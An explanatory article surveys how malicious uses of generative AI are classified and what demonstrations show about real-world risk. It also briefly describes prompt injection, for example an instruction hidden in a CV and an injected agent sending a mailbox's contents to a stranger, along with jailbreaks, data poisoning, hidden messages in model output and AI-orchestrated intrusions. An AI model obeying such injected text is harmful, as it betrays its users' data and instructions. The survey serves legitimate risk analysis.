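# Malicious uses of generative AI: how they are classified and how far demonstrated attacks carry over to the real world

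## What malicious use means and what a demonstration can show

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Developers train a model on very large collections of existing material, and the model learns patterns that let it produce, for example, an essay, a picture of an event that never happened, or a minute of speech in a particular person's voice. The chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney are well-known examples. Most people use such software for ordinary work, but some use it to deceive, defraud, harass or break into computers. Governments also worry that people might use it for help with a biological or chemical weapon.

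Evidence about these activities comes in forms that are hard to compare. A newspaper might report a fraud, a laboratory might publish an attack it carried out on its own test machines, and an AI company might announce that it has closed some accounts. Comparing such reports requires a few terms, most of them borrowed from computer security and experimental methodology.

### Misuse, accidents and malfunctions

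*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines misuse as any deliberate use of generative AI, by a person or an organisation, that carries out or helps with an action that may cause harm. Attacks on the AI systems themselves also count. The definition builds on *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter, 2022), a typology of the malicious use and abuse of AI.

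Under Marchal and colleagues' definition, the use must be deliberate, but the harm need only be possible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science commissioned by governments, defines malicious use more narrowly, as using something to cause harm intentionally. Consider a campaign consultant who fills a candidate's website with invented news stories. The consultant wants votes and may never think of a victim. Marchal and colleagues' definition covers this case, but it is doubtful whether the narrower one does. Researchers who use the wider definition will therefore count more cases than those who use the narrower one, even if both groups study the same events.

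Both definitions leave out accidents and malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions (the system fails to work as its developer or user intended) and systemic risks, which arise from the way AI changes institutions and habits, for example by disrupting a labour market. The same text can result from a malfunction or from misuse. A chatbot that invents a cure for diabetes in answer to an honest question has malfunctioned. If a seller of fake pills asks for an article praising that cure and gets one, the software has done what its user wanted, and the case is misuse. The two cases differ in the user's purpose, which an outsider often has to guess. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred motives from the context in press reports.

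The person or group behind an act of misuse is the threat actor, a term that covers a lone teenager and an intelligence service alike. A tactic is the type of harmful action, as distinct from the goal it serves. Impersonation is a tactic. One actor may impersonate a company director to steal money and another may impersonate a politician to swing an election, a difference on which Marchal and colleagues build their catalogue of misuse. (Specialists who work with ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of computer intrusions, give the word another sense: the attacker's aim at one stage of an intrusion.)

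### AI as the tool and AI as the target

Marchal and colleagues divide misuse of generative AI into exploiting its capabilities, as when a fraudster clones a voice, and compromising the systems themselves. Someone who plants corrupted examples in a model's training data is doing the latter by exploiting a weakness in the model, and the victim may be the company that built it or anyone who later relies on its answers.

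Some attackers target a system only so that they can use it as a tool. Most commercial models have safeguards against misuse: the model refuses certain requests, filters screen inputs and outputs, and the company monitors its users and bans accounts. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get round the restrictions on a model's output. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the mixing of untrusted text with an application designer's instructions, so that the model may follow the attacker's text as instructions.

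Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives an example of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one applicant hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in a document the model reads instead of typing it into the model.

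Writers distinguish jailbreaks from injections in different ways. Marchal and colleagues distinguish them by extent, so that an injection usually steers a single query, while a jailbreak aims to disable a model's safety restrictions altogether. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes them by who attacks and why. In its glossary, a jailbreak comes from the system's own user and targets the restrictions on the system's output. NIST's distinction is easier to apply to a particular case, because one can usually find out who typed the text, while it is harder to establish what share of a model's defences failed.

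Injection matters more as models gain the ability to act. An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with little human direction. It may search the web, read a mailbox, or write and run a program. An injection that would make a chatbot give a bad answer may make an agent with access to a mailbox send the contents to a stranger. Attackers can also use agents themselves. Orchestration is the software and instructions that link one or more agents into a continuous operation, and an attacker who builds it well may have little left to do by hand.

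### A cloned voice and twenty volunteers

Suppose a research team uses a recording of a university department head to clone their voice, so that a computer can speak any sentence in it. The team plays 20 volunteers from the department a short phone message in which the cloned voice asks for an urgent payment. Twelve say they believe the head left the message.

The team has produced a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that an attack can work under conditions its makers chose. Here the team chose the voice, the wording, the quality of the line and the listeners. A technique is in use in the wild when real attackers use it against people or systems that have not consented, as would happen if a criminal gang played such a message to an accounts clerk.

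Twelve out of 20 gives an attack success rate of 60%. Even if the 20 were a random sample of the department, the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. The rate also depends on what the team counted as a success. It counted volunteers who said they believed the message, but the danger it has in mind is a payment. This raises doubts about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The rate could overstate the danger, because a volunteer may believe the message and still ring the head back before paying. It could also understate the danger, because a volunteer may have guessed the purpose of the study and listened for a fake far more carefully than people do at work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this second distortion among the threats to studies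 of this kind.

It is also not yet clear that the clone convinced the volunteers, who might have believed any message that gave the head's name. To find out, the team needs a comparison group, with volunteers assigned at random to hear one message or the other. A study has internal validity if the thing under study caused the difference it found. Such a study can still mislead. The *Principles and Guidelines* describes a well-established effect on a badly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question".

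External validity is whether a result holds for people, targets and conditions other than those studied. University staff in a quiet room differ from a pensioner called at dinner time, and one department head's voice may be easier to copy than most. The true rate elsewhere could be lower or higher than the original 12 out of 20, and that result doesn't show which.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Suppose the team recruits 20 more volunteers, randomly assigns everyone to the two groups, and plays the second group the same message from a human mimic. Nine people believe the mimic, compared with 12 for the clone. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it, so here it is three listeners in 20, or 15 percentage points, though with groups this small, chance alone would often produce such a gap. If the team had compared the clone with silence, the whole 60% would have seemed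 to be due to AI.

How much a model appears to help an attacker depends largely on what it is compared with. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage that a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Elsewhere the term is used loosely, so two organisations can both report "uplift" but have measured different things. According to the *Principles and Guidelines*, the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to what bad actors could do, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

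A higher success rate per attempt is also only one way an attacker can benefit from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes it from launching more attacks and from targeting larger, better-defended victims. A voice clone that convinces no more listeners than a good mimic could still matter a great deal, because mimics are scarce and software can make calls all day.

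Marginal risk is the risk an AI model adds to what existing tools and knowledge already allow. Unlike uplift, which concerns what the attacker achieves, it concerns the harm to society, so it has to take account of defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely actors, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds risk given both, asks how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The paper applies these steps to models that anyone can download, but they suit any model.

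The marginal risk of voice cloning depends partly on existing defences, since telephone fraudsters impersonated bosses and relatives long before AI. If a finance office already calls back on a known number before every payment, that habit stops a cloned voice as surely as a human mimic, so the marginal risk to that office is small however convincing the voice. A grandparent with no such habit is more exposed. Defences can also change, as families may agree on a password or banks may delay unusual transfers. The baseline is also open to argument, since one can measure added risk against a world without the model or one in which its developer released it with tighter controls.

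### The four claims

People who read "cloned voice fools 12 of 20" may conclude that the fraud is possible, that it is reliable, that criminals commit it, or that it adds harm, and each conclusion needs its own evidence.

Showing that an attack is possible requires the least evidence. One listener who really believed the message would be enough, and the team found twelve. But this shows only that people can believe the message under the study's conditions. A completed theft requires further steps that nobody in the study attempted.

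Showing that an attack is reliable means measuring how often it succeeds. This requires many trials with different voices, scripts and listeners, including wary listeners, and a record of the failures. If the team tried five voices and published only the best result, the 60% figure is the success rate for the best of the five voices, not for a typical one.

An experiment on volunteers, however many take part, cannot establish that criminals use the demonstrated attack outside the laboratory. That evidence has to come from victims, police, companies or the criminals themselves. All of these sources are open to selection effects, because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded. Police rarely hear of a fraud that the victim never noticed or was too ashamed to report. Newspapers favour striking cases, a bias that Marchal and colleagues acknowledge in their own collection of press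 reports. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that no attacks happened, and even a hundred reported cases may not be typical.

Showing that AI has added harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. If a gang replaces its human callers with cloned voices and steals the same amount from the same number of people, criminals are using AI but the harm has not grown. Most studies of misuse do not attempt this comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues that such an analysis can be sound within its scope but insufficient on its own to show increased risk.

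The four are only loosely connected, and one does not always depend on the one before. Criminals may adopt an unreliable technique because attempts cost almost nothing; a caller who can ring ten thousand people can accept a success rate of one in a thousand. They may also ignore a reliable technique because an older one is cheaper. According to research cited in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), tests that look only at what a model can do may misjudge the risk because they leave out cost, barriers to entry and scale. Estimating the threat from a success rate requires all of these quantities.

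There is an argument for acting before all the evidence is in. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Someone who fears a very large harm can reasonably ask for precautions just because that harm is possible. But that is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and it does not make the other three claims any more certain.

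### The kinds of evidence

Classification schemes come before the evidence because every count or comparison depends on which cases an analyst groups together. Counts of reported incidents and crimes show which kinds of misuse the press, the police and the maintainers of incident databases notice. Laboratory demonstrations show whether an attack can work at all, under conditions that the researchers describe. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and red-team exercises, in which testers search a system for flaws, measure how often a particular model gives harmful help or completes a harmful task when someone tries to make it.

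Experiments with human participants use a comparison group to test whether access to AI changes what people can do, or whether its output changes what they believe. AI companies' records show what users caught misusing their models were trying to do. Traces of real intrusions, logs of attackers' requests to AI models, and conversations on criminal forums show how attackers fit AI into their work and what they think of it. Comparing earlier demonstrations and forecasts with later events shows how well they predicted misuse.

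## Categories based on harm, tactic and goal

A finance worker sent $25 million to fraudsters who had used generative AI to impersonate several of the worker's colleagues on a video call. Marchal et al. include the case in their collection of press reports. An analyst could classify it by harm (financial loss), tactic (impersonation) or goal (theft). Classifying it by harm groups it with thefts that didn't involve AI, while classifying it by tactic groups it with faked recordings of politicians. The main classification schemes differ in this choice, mostly because they were designed for different purposes.

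### Digital, physical and political security

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) sorts threats by what they endanger. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Physical security concerns physical attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with drones. Political security concerns a society's ability to hold free and truthful discussions and to make policy legitimately.

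The scheme grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. They wanted to help people foresee attacks and prepare for them, and they considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They had few cases to sort and knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, so they reasoned from the properties of the technology.

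Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim, illustrates this reasoning. It works better than bulk phishing, but someone has to pick the victim, study their contacts and write something plausible. If software does that work, more people can attempt the fraud, and each of them can attempt it more often. They can also target people who would not have justified an afternoon's research, because the software needs only a few seconds. Brundage and colleagues concluded from arguments like this that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the character of a typical attack.

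Brundage and colleagues illustrate each domain with scenarios that they say are "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so the validity of the categories does not depend on how many of the scenarios came true. In one, a cleaning robot enters a ministry's car park, joins the ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister with a hidden bomb. This scenario is listed under physical security, though killing a minister is also a political attack. They acknowledge that their domains are not mutually exclusive.

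The video-call fraud goes under digital security, where one scenario has chatbots that win a victim's trust in long conversations and may eventually pose as another person in a video chat. But the label is a misleading description of the crime. In Marchal and colleagues' short account, nobody breaks into a computer. The worker believed the faces on the screen and sent the money. A manager who reads "digital security" may buy better software when the weak point was how the firm approved payments. The label also separates the fraud from the most technically similar misuse, faked video of a head of state, which Brundage and colleagues put under political security.

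### Tactics drawn from press reports

Six years later, Marchal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Google's Jigsaw unit, had real cases to classify. They first drew up an initial list of tactics from academic and other literature on malicious uses. They then collected press reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using monitoring software that flagged possible abuses on social media, blogs and news sites, and searching by hand with a list of keywords. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases.

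Two researchers independently read each report and noted the tactics it described. The team revised the categories as new patterns appeared, and the two readers settled disagreements by discussion. When a report gave enough detail, they also recorded who had acted, their goal and their target.

The researchers found ten tactics that exploit what a model can do, five of which involve realistic depictions of people. They distinguished these five by whether the output shows a real or invented person, whether the depiction is static or interacts in real time, and how the actor uses it. Impersonation is a fake of a real person that acts on that person's behalf in real time. Appropriated likeness is a static depiction of a real person, such as a picture of a celebrity in a country they have never visited. A sockpuppet is an invented person who takes part in public life, such as a fake expert.

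Sexual images of adults and sexual images of children each have their own category, regardless of the answers to the three questions. Marchal and colleagues separate them because such images do exceptional damage and because AI companies' policies generally forbid them, however the maker intends to use them.

| Tactic | What the actor does | Example from the press |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Acts as a real person | Automated calls in President Biden's voice, apparently to keep New Hampshire voters at home |
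| Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's features | Photographs of detained Indian wrestlers, altered so that they smile |
| Sockpuppeting | Invents people or accounts | Fake accounts that defend the UAE's presidency of a climate summit |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Makes sexual images of an adult | Sexual images of celebrities |
| Child sexual abuse material | Makes sexual images of children | Such images on sale on a shopping site |
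| Falsification | Fabricates evidence, documents or events | Invented pictures of the Israel–Hamas conflict |
| Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's work without permission | An imitation of a specialist book, on sale on Amazon |
| Counterfeit | Passes off an imitation as the original | Fraudulent copies of the chatbots Bard and ChatGPT |
| Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies work | Researchers' mass emails to US state legislators |
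| Targeting and personalisation | Tailors output to particular people | Phishing emails written with the chatbot WormGPT |

A separate list covers tactics that compromise AI systems. Besides prompt injection and jailbreaking, the tactics that target the model include adversarial inputs, which are altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model commit errors such as labeling a panda as a gibbon. Model diversion is the repurposing of a model, often a freely available one, for ends its developer did not intend. Model extraction means obtaining a model's architecture or parameters, and steganography means hiding messages in its output. In the remaining tactics, an attacker poisons the training data, exposes private information in it, or steals it.

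Marchal and colleagues count eight of these tactics in their text but list nine in their tables, and they do not explain the difference. They describe prompt injection as a form of adversarial input, and counting the two as one would give eight. Steganography also fits the heading poorly, because two people who pass secret messages through a model's output are using the model as a tool, without necessarily attacking it.

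The researchers also coded the goal of each case, using 16 labels that range from fraud to parody and include "unclear". They called each recurring combination of a goal and one or more tactics a strategy. Content farming, for example, combines falsification with scaling, as when someone publishes masses of invented articles to earn advertising revenue.

Separating tactics from goals helps people who build safeguards, a group Marchal and colleagues had in mind. A filter can sometimes detect a request to imitate a named person, but it is much less likely to detect whether the user wants to make money, win votes or make a joke.

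This scheme classifies the video-call fraud as impersonation, with scam and fraud as the goal and "phishing scam" as the strategy, a label that also covers bulk emails to strangers. Marchal and colleagues did not record how much each victim lost, so a case in which a parent sends a few hundred dollars to a cloned voice gets the same codes as the one in which the firm lost $25 million. Anyone who wants to know which kinds of fraud cause the largest losses would have to return to the original reports.

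### Surveys for researchers, governments and companies

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem. There were too many classifications, and they used the same word for different risks and different words for the same one. The team therefore sorted other people's descriptions of risk instead of events. They searched more than 17,000 records for documents that classify AI risks, and by March 2025 they had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 such documents. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, gives newer totals of 1,725 risks and 74 frameworks.

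The team started with an existing taxonomy that fitted fairly well, sorted risks into it, and revised it whenever a risk did not fit, until the categories stopped changing. They built two schemes this way, because some authors had classified risks by cause and others by form. The first scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after the system's release. The second has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its domain for malicious actors has three subdomains: influence and surveillance at scale, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud and targeted manipulation.

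The video-call fraud therefore has a human cause, is intentional, happens after release and belongs to the fraud subdomain. This classification is accurate but very coarse, because the same subdomain includes a student's plagiarised essay and sexual images made to humiliate someone. An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the categories to reported incidents, listed 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, about three-quarters, under this subdomain.

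It is also clearer to refer to the scheme's subdomains by name than by number. In the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two numbers are swapped.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by Bengio and colleagues, divides malicious use into four subjects: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. This edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it omits subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition covered. The four headings follow different principles. The first names a product (content), the second an effect on the victim (manipulation), and the last a type of weapon.

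The video-call fraud involving the finance worker fits two of the categories that Bengio and colleagues use. They discuss faked executives and the resulting transfers under criminal activity. Under manipulation, which they describe as influencing someone without that person's full awareness or understanding, they discuss criminals who use AI-generated content to make people send money. A reader who wants to know both how convincing such fakes are and how easily people yield to them has to combine two chapters, though Bengio and colleagues provide cross-references.

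AI companies' safety frameworks serve a narrower purpose, which is to explain how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Slattery and colleagues say early examples from Anthropic (2023) and Google DeepMind (2024) cover only a narrow set of risk types. The risks that most worry developers at this stage can be very severe. Several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

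A framework confined to harms on that scale has no category for a theft of $25 million. The omission is reasonable in a document about what a new model might make possible, and the company can still forbid fraud in its terms of use. However, a list of severe risks does not cover all the ways people misuse AI.

| Scheme | Material | Place of the video-call fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Scenarios and early demonstrations | Digital security |
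| Marchal and colleagues | Press reports | Impersonation, for scam and fraud |
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks described in other classifications | Malicious actors: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Bengio and colleagues | Published research and documented incidents | Criminal activity, with a claim to manipulation |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Capabilities of new models | None, if the framework covers only the most severe harms |

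None of these labels indicates what AI contributed to the fraud, so even a large, well-sorted collection of such cases cannot by itself show the marginal risk from AI.

### Overlap and gaps

Bengio and colleagues warn that their broader categories of risk are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Overlap causes little trouble in a survey, which can discuss a subject in one chapter and mention it in another, but it is a more serious problem when counting cases. Marchal and colleagues allowed a case to have several tactics, so their totals for tactics add up to more than the number of cases. They assigned each case only one goal, the one they believed was primary.

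The category assigned to a sexual fake can depend on which goal is treated as primary. Marchal and colleagues list a service that "undresses" people in photographs under profit, the use of such images to bully someone under harassment, and their use for blackmail under fraud. One image might fall under all three. If a site sells an image to a teenager who then uses it to bully a classmate, the primary goal recorded depends on whether the journalist wrote about the site or about the bullying at school.

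Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant category, although they acknowledge that many risks span several domains. They give the example of disinformation made with AI, which could belong under misinformation or malicious actors. A researcher who looks only under malicious actors will miss some of this disinformation, as well as most attacks on AI systems, which have a subdomain under privacy and security.

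What a scheme covers depends heavily on its source material. Marchal and colleagues worked from press reports, and they warn that these probably include too few covert attacks, such as using AI to disguise malicious code. Their categories have the same bias. No tactic covers writing malware, which they code as a mixture of scaling and personalisation, close to mass-produced clickbait. No tactic covers technical advice on a weapon either, although governments and AI companies take that danger very seriously.

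Brundage and colleagues worked from scenarios, so they could include attacks nobody had attempted, but a scenario only had to be plausible to be included. Slattery and colleagues inherit the gaps in the documents they collected, most of which do not define risk or explain how their categories were chosen. They also excluded documents that deal with only one category of risk, which tends to leave out specialised catalogues of misuse, where the finest distinctions are likely to be.

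The Repository's percentages can be misread for a related reason. Malicious actors account for 16% of the risks in the 2025 version and appear in 71% of the documents, but these figures measure what the writers of classifications chose to mention. Slattery and colleagues state that the database does not convey a risk's likelihood or impact.

### Agreement between coders

Categories are of little use for counting cases unless two people who read the same case usually choose the same category. Raw agreement can make a scheme look more reliable than it is, because coders sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two coders each decide whether 100 cases involve impersonation. Each says yes to 30, and they agree on 80. If each had picked 30 cases at random, they would still agree on about 58, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by measuring how much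 of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved. In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate.

Marchal and colleagues publish neither kind of figure. Discussion between coders is a sensible way to agree on one list, but it does not record how often they differed at first or over which tactics. The team also revised the categories to fit the cases it was sorting, so the good fit is not independent evidence that the categories work. An independent test would require new coders to apply the finished definitions to later cases.

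Judging by the published examples, they might find it difficult. The faked Biden calls count as impersonation, although such calls normally play a recording and cannot interact with anyone. Politicians also had their own voices simulated for calls to voters in the voters' own language, and these calls count as appropriated likeness. The politicians' consent may explain the difference, but consent is not one of the three questions.

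Cases involving dead people are harder to classify. Marchal and colleagues count recreating a shooting victim's voice to plead for gun reform as impersonation, but they count a fake video of a dead person describing their own death as sockpuppeting, even though a sockpuppet is by definition an invented person. They are also inconsistent about goals. They discuss the shooting victims' voices in their text as a way to increase a message's reach, but list the same use in their appendix as opinion manipulation.

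The video call is easier to classify, since few coders would dispute that it was impersonation for money. But coders still could not clearly answer the question about real-time interaction, because the published account does not establish whether the false colleagues replied to the worker or were recordings.

Slattery and colleagues report agreement on which articles to include, but not on how to categorise the risks. In a practice round, two screeners made the same decision on 21 of 23 articles. For each included document, one person extracted the risks and one other person assigned the categories, with discussion where it seemed necessary. The team acknowledges that this leaves room for error and subjective bias.

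The Repository's classifications also followed each document's wording closely, so phrasing could determine whether a risk was attributed to AI or to humans. A sentence that begins "the model generates" makes the AI system look like the cause, even if the writer meant to blame the developers. The near-even split between risks caused by AI (41%) and by humans (39%) may therefore partly reflect how the documents were phrased.

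The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, applies the Repository's categories to its entries automatically and labels its description of the scheme provisional. Software can apply a rule more consistently than a tired reader, but if a category's definition is vague, only a comparison with careful human coding would show how the software interprets it.

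### Uses that break no rule

Some of the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected are hard to call attacks. Supporters of an Argentine presidential candidate used AI to portray him as a soldier in battle. TikTok users gave AI voices to dead or missing children, who described what had happened to them. Other people filled online shops with poor-quality AI-written books. Marchal and colleagues point out that uses like these often break no AI company's rules and involve no open malice.

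One can reasonably object to including these cases in a catalogue of misuse. Politicians used flattering paintings and posters long before AI, and a category that includes both a flattering campaign video and a theft may be too broad to be useful. Brundage and colleagues' definition requires an aim to undermine someone's security, which would exclude most of these cases. They also set aside indirect threats, which would exclude the slow, combined effects of many acts that look harmless.

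The argument for keeping them is that the harm may not depend on malice. If voters cannot tell which pictures of a candidate are real, it hardly matters to them whether the campaign meant harm. A lot of fabricated material may also make people doubt genuine evidence. Marchal and colleagues cite public figures who dismissed unwelcome evidence as AI-generated, an effect known as the liar's dividend. People can make that excuse without using AI, so the harm does not fit naturally into a scheme that sorts uses of AI.

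People who attack AI systems for good reasons pose the opposite difficulty. Marchal and colleagues count any such attack as misuse, and nearly all the ones in their collection were research demonstrations or tests. One of the two exceptions was a tool that lets artists make invisible changes to their own pictures, so that a model trained on them without permission learns badly. Using it is data poisoning by any technical definition, but many people would call it self-defence.

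Marchal and colleagues deal with this by labelling each goal "adversarial", "not inherently adversarial" or "benevolent". Readers can then set research and parody aside while those cases stay in the record, which is a better solution than widening or narrowing the definition of "misuse". But the labels are easily lost when someone quotes only the total, and they affect a large share of it. The most common goal in the collection, influencing opinion, is labelled "not inherently adversarial".

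## Categories based on the attacker and the stage of an attack

Labels for harm, tactic and goal do not show how far an attack got. If one firm blocks a malicious email and another loses its customer records to the same email, both cases may get the same labels. The labels also show little about the attacker's skill, money or patience. Both kinds of information matter when judging a demonstration, because demonstrations usually cover only part of an attack and assume a particular kind of attacker, often without describing that attacker.

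### The kill chain

In US military doctrine, a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to computer intrusions. They worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and were concerned with well-funded groups that spend years stealing commercial or military secrets. They divide an intrusion into seven stages:

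1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses and researches a target.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder packages harmful code in something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, because of a software flaw or a user's mistake.
5. Installation: the intruder sets up lasting access.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the intruder, who can now direct it.
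7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines.

The intruder has to complete every stage, so defenders can stop an attempt by blocking any one of them. They can also use what they learn from a blocked attempt to stop later ones. In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, defenders block a malicious delivery in December and discover that it relied on a previously unknown software flaw. In March the same intruders change the packaging and delivery but exploit the same flaw, and they fail again.

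This advantage depends on intruders reusing tools and infrastructure, which Hutchins and colleagues argue they must do to keep their costs down. If a model can cheaply rewrite an intruder's tools for each new victim, defenders will learn less from each failed attempt. Hutchins and colleagues also assume that a person directs the infected machine from a keyboard, but an AI agent can now do this.

The chain helps show how much of an attack a study covers. A study in which a model writes convincing phishing emails provides evidence about delivery but little about the later stages. If the stages were independent, an intruder with a 90% chance of success at each of the seven would complete the chain only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

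### ATT&CK and ATLAS

ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes what intruders do in much more detail than the kill chain. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a technique as a way of achieving a tactic, which in ATT&CK means an aim such as obtaining passwords. Some techniques have more specific versions called sub-techniques.

The same action can fall under different techniques, depending on its purpose. Deleting files, for example, counts as evading defences if the intruder is hiding their tracks, and as destroying data if the aim is to harm the victim. An analyst therefore has to judge the intruder's purpose, just as people do when they classify press reports by goal.

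MITRE released ATT&CK in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics, all for Windows systems. The version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October has 227 techniques and 15 tactics for business networks. Part of this growth comes from MITRE adding other operating systems and cloud services, so it does not measure how much more inventive intruders have become. MITRE also sometimes redraws categories. According to its *Updates* (2026) for April, it split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so tactic counts from before and after that change are not directly comparable.

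Most entries come from public reports of real incidents, which is the catalogue's main strength but also makes it slow to include new behaviour. An intruder has to do something new, the victim or an investigator has to notice and report it, and MITRE has to review the report and publish a new version. MITRE updates the catalogue twice a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Strom and colleagues write that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, though MITRE also uses some non-public evidence.

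AI-run intrusions are an example of this delay. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to the version of MITRE's framework then in use and found no identifier for autonomous orchestration. MITRE's October release added techniques that involve AI, as well as an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

Until a catalogue has a code for a new behaviour, analysts can record only its familiar parts. An intrusion run by an AI agent may then look like a list of well-known techniques, even if its speed or lack of human direction was new. A finding that attackers with AI "use only known techniques" may therefore partly reflect gaps in the catalogue.

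Not every entry in ATT&CK is proof of criminal use. It also includes some published research on attack methods, because intruders have been known to adopt such methods. Strom and colleagues allow entries with no reported use in the wild if MITRE judges that use likely.

ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It covers planting false information in an AI agent's memory, for example, whereas using a chatbot to write malware falls under ATT&CK. An attack that takes over a company's agent and uses it to break into the rest of the network would need entries from both. Neither suits the video-call fraud, which involved no known break-in. MITRE has a separate Fight Fraud Framework for the behaviour of fraudsters.

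Since September 2025, the ATLAS data have included a maturity level for techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

These levels separate proofs of concept from real-world use, which most schemes based on harm or tactic do not. But a single incident is enough to put a technique at the top level, "realized", so the label does not mean that the technique is common, reliable or especially harmful. Criminals may also already be using a "feasible" technique without anyone having reported it.

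MITRE has tried to shorten the delay. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that MITRE has produced a first rapid report on emerging incidents. Faster publication helps only with attacks that someone has noticed and reported.

### Profiles written before any attack

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to think about people who have not yet attacked anyone. The decision is hardest for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall it afterwards. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that catalogues of past behaviour are poorly suited to this task. Zhang proposes that developers describe potential attackers by six attributes, each divided into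 four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types requests into existing products | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has no relevant knowledge | Has intuitive mastery and can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
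| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Earlier schemes often combined such attributes. As Zhang describes it, RAND sorted people who might steal an AI model into five groups, including a single proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Zhang's attributes can vary separately, so they can describe, for example, a small extremist cell with expertise and patience but little money or equipment.

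Zhang's tiers are also based on past cases. The money tiers draw on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers combine how long terrorists spent preparing with how long intruders stayed in a network before detection, which are different phases of an attack. Zhang treats both as rough proxies. If AI makes attacks cheaper or faster, future attackers may achieve more at a given tier than past attackers did.

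It is also unclear whether two people would assign the same tiers. Zhang judged the scheme against a published checklist but did not test whether different coders agreed, and one of the two worked examples seems inconsistent. Zhang places a graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer products in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models, but the description fits the lowest tier.

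The six attributes do not include motive. This keeps the scheme focused on what an attacker could do, but two groups with the same profile may choose very different targets, and one may be much more willing to risk arrest than the other.

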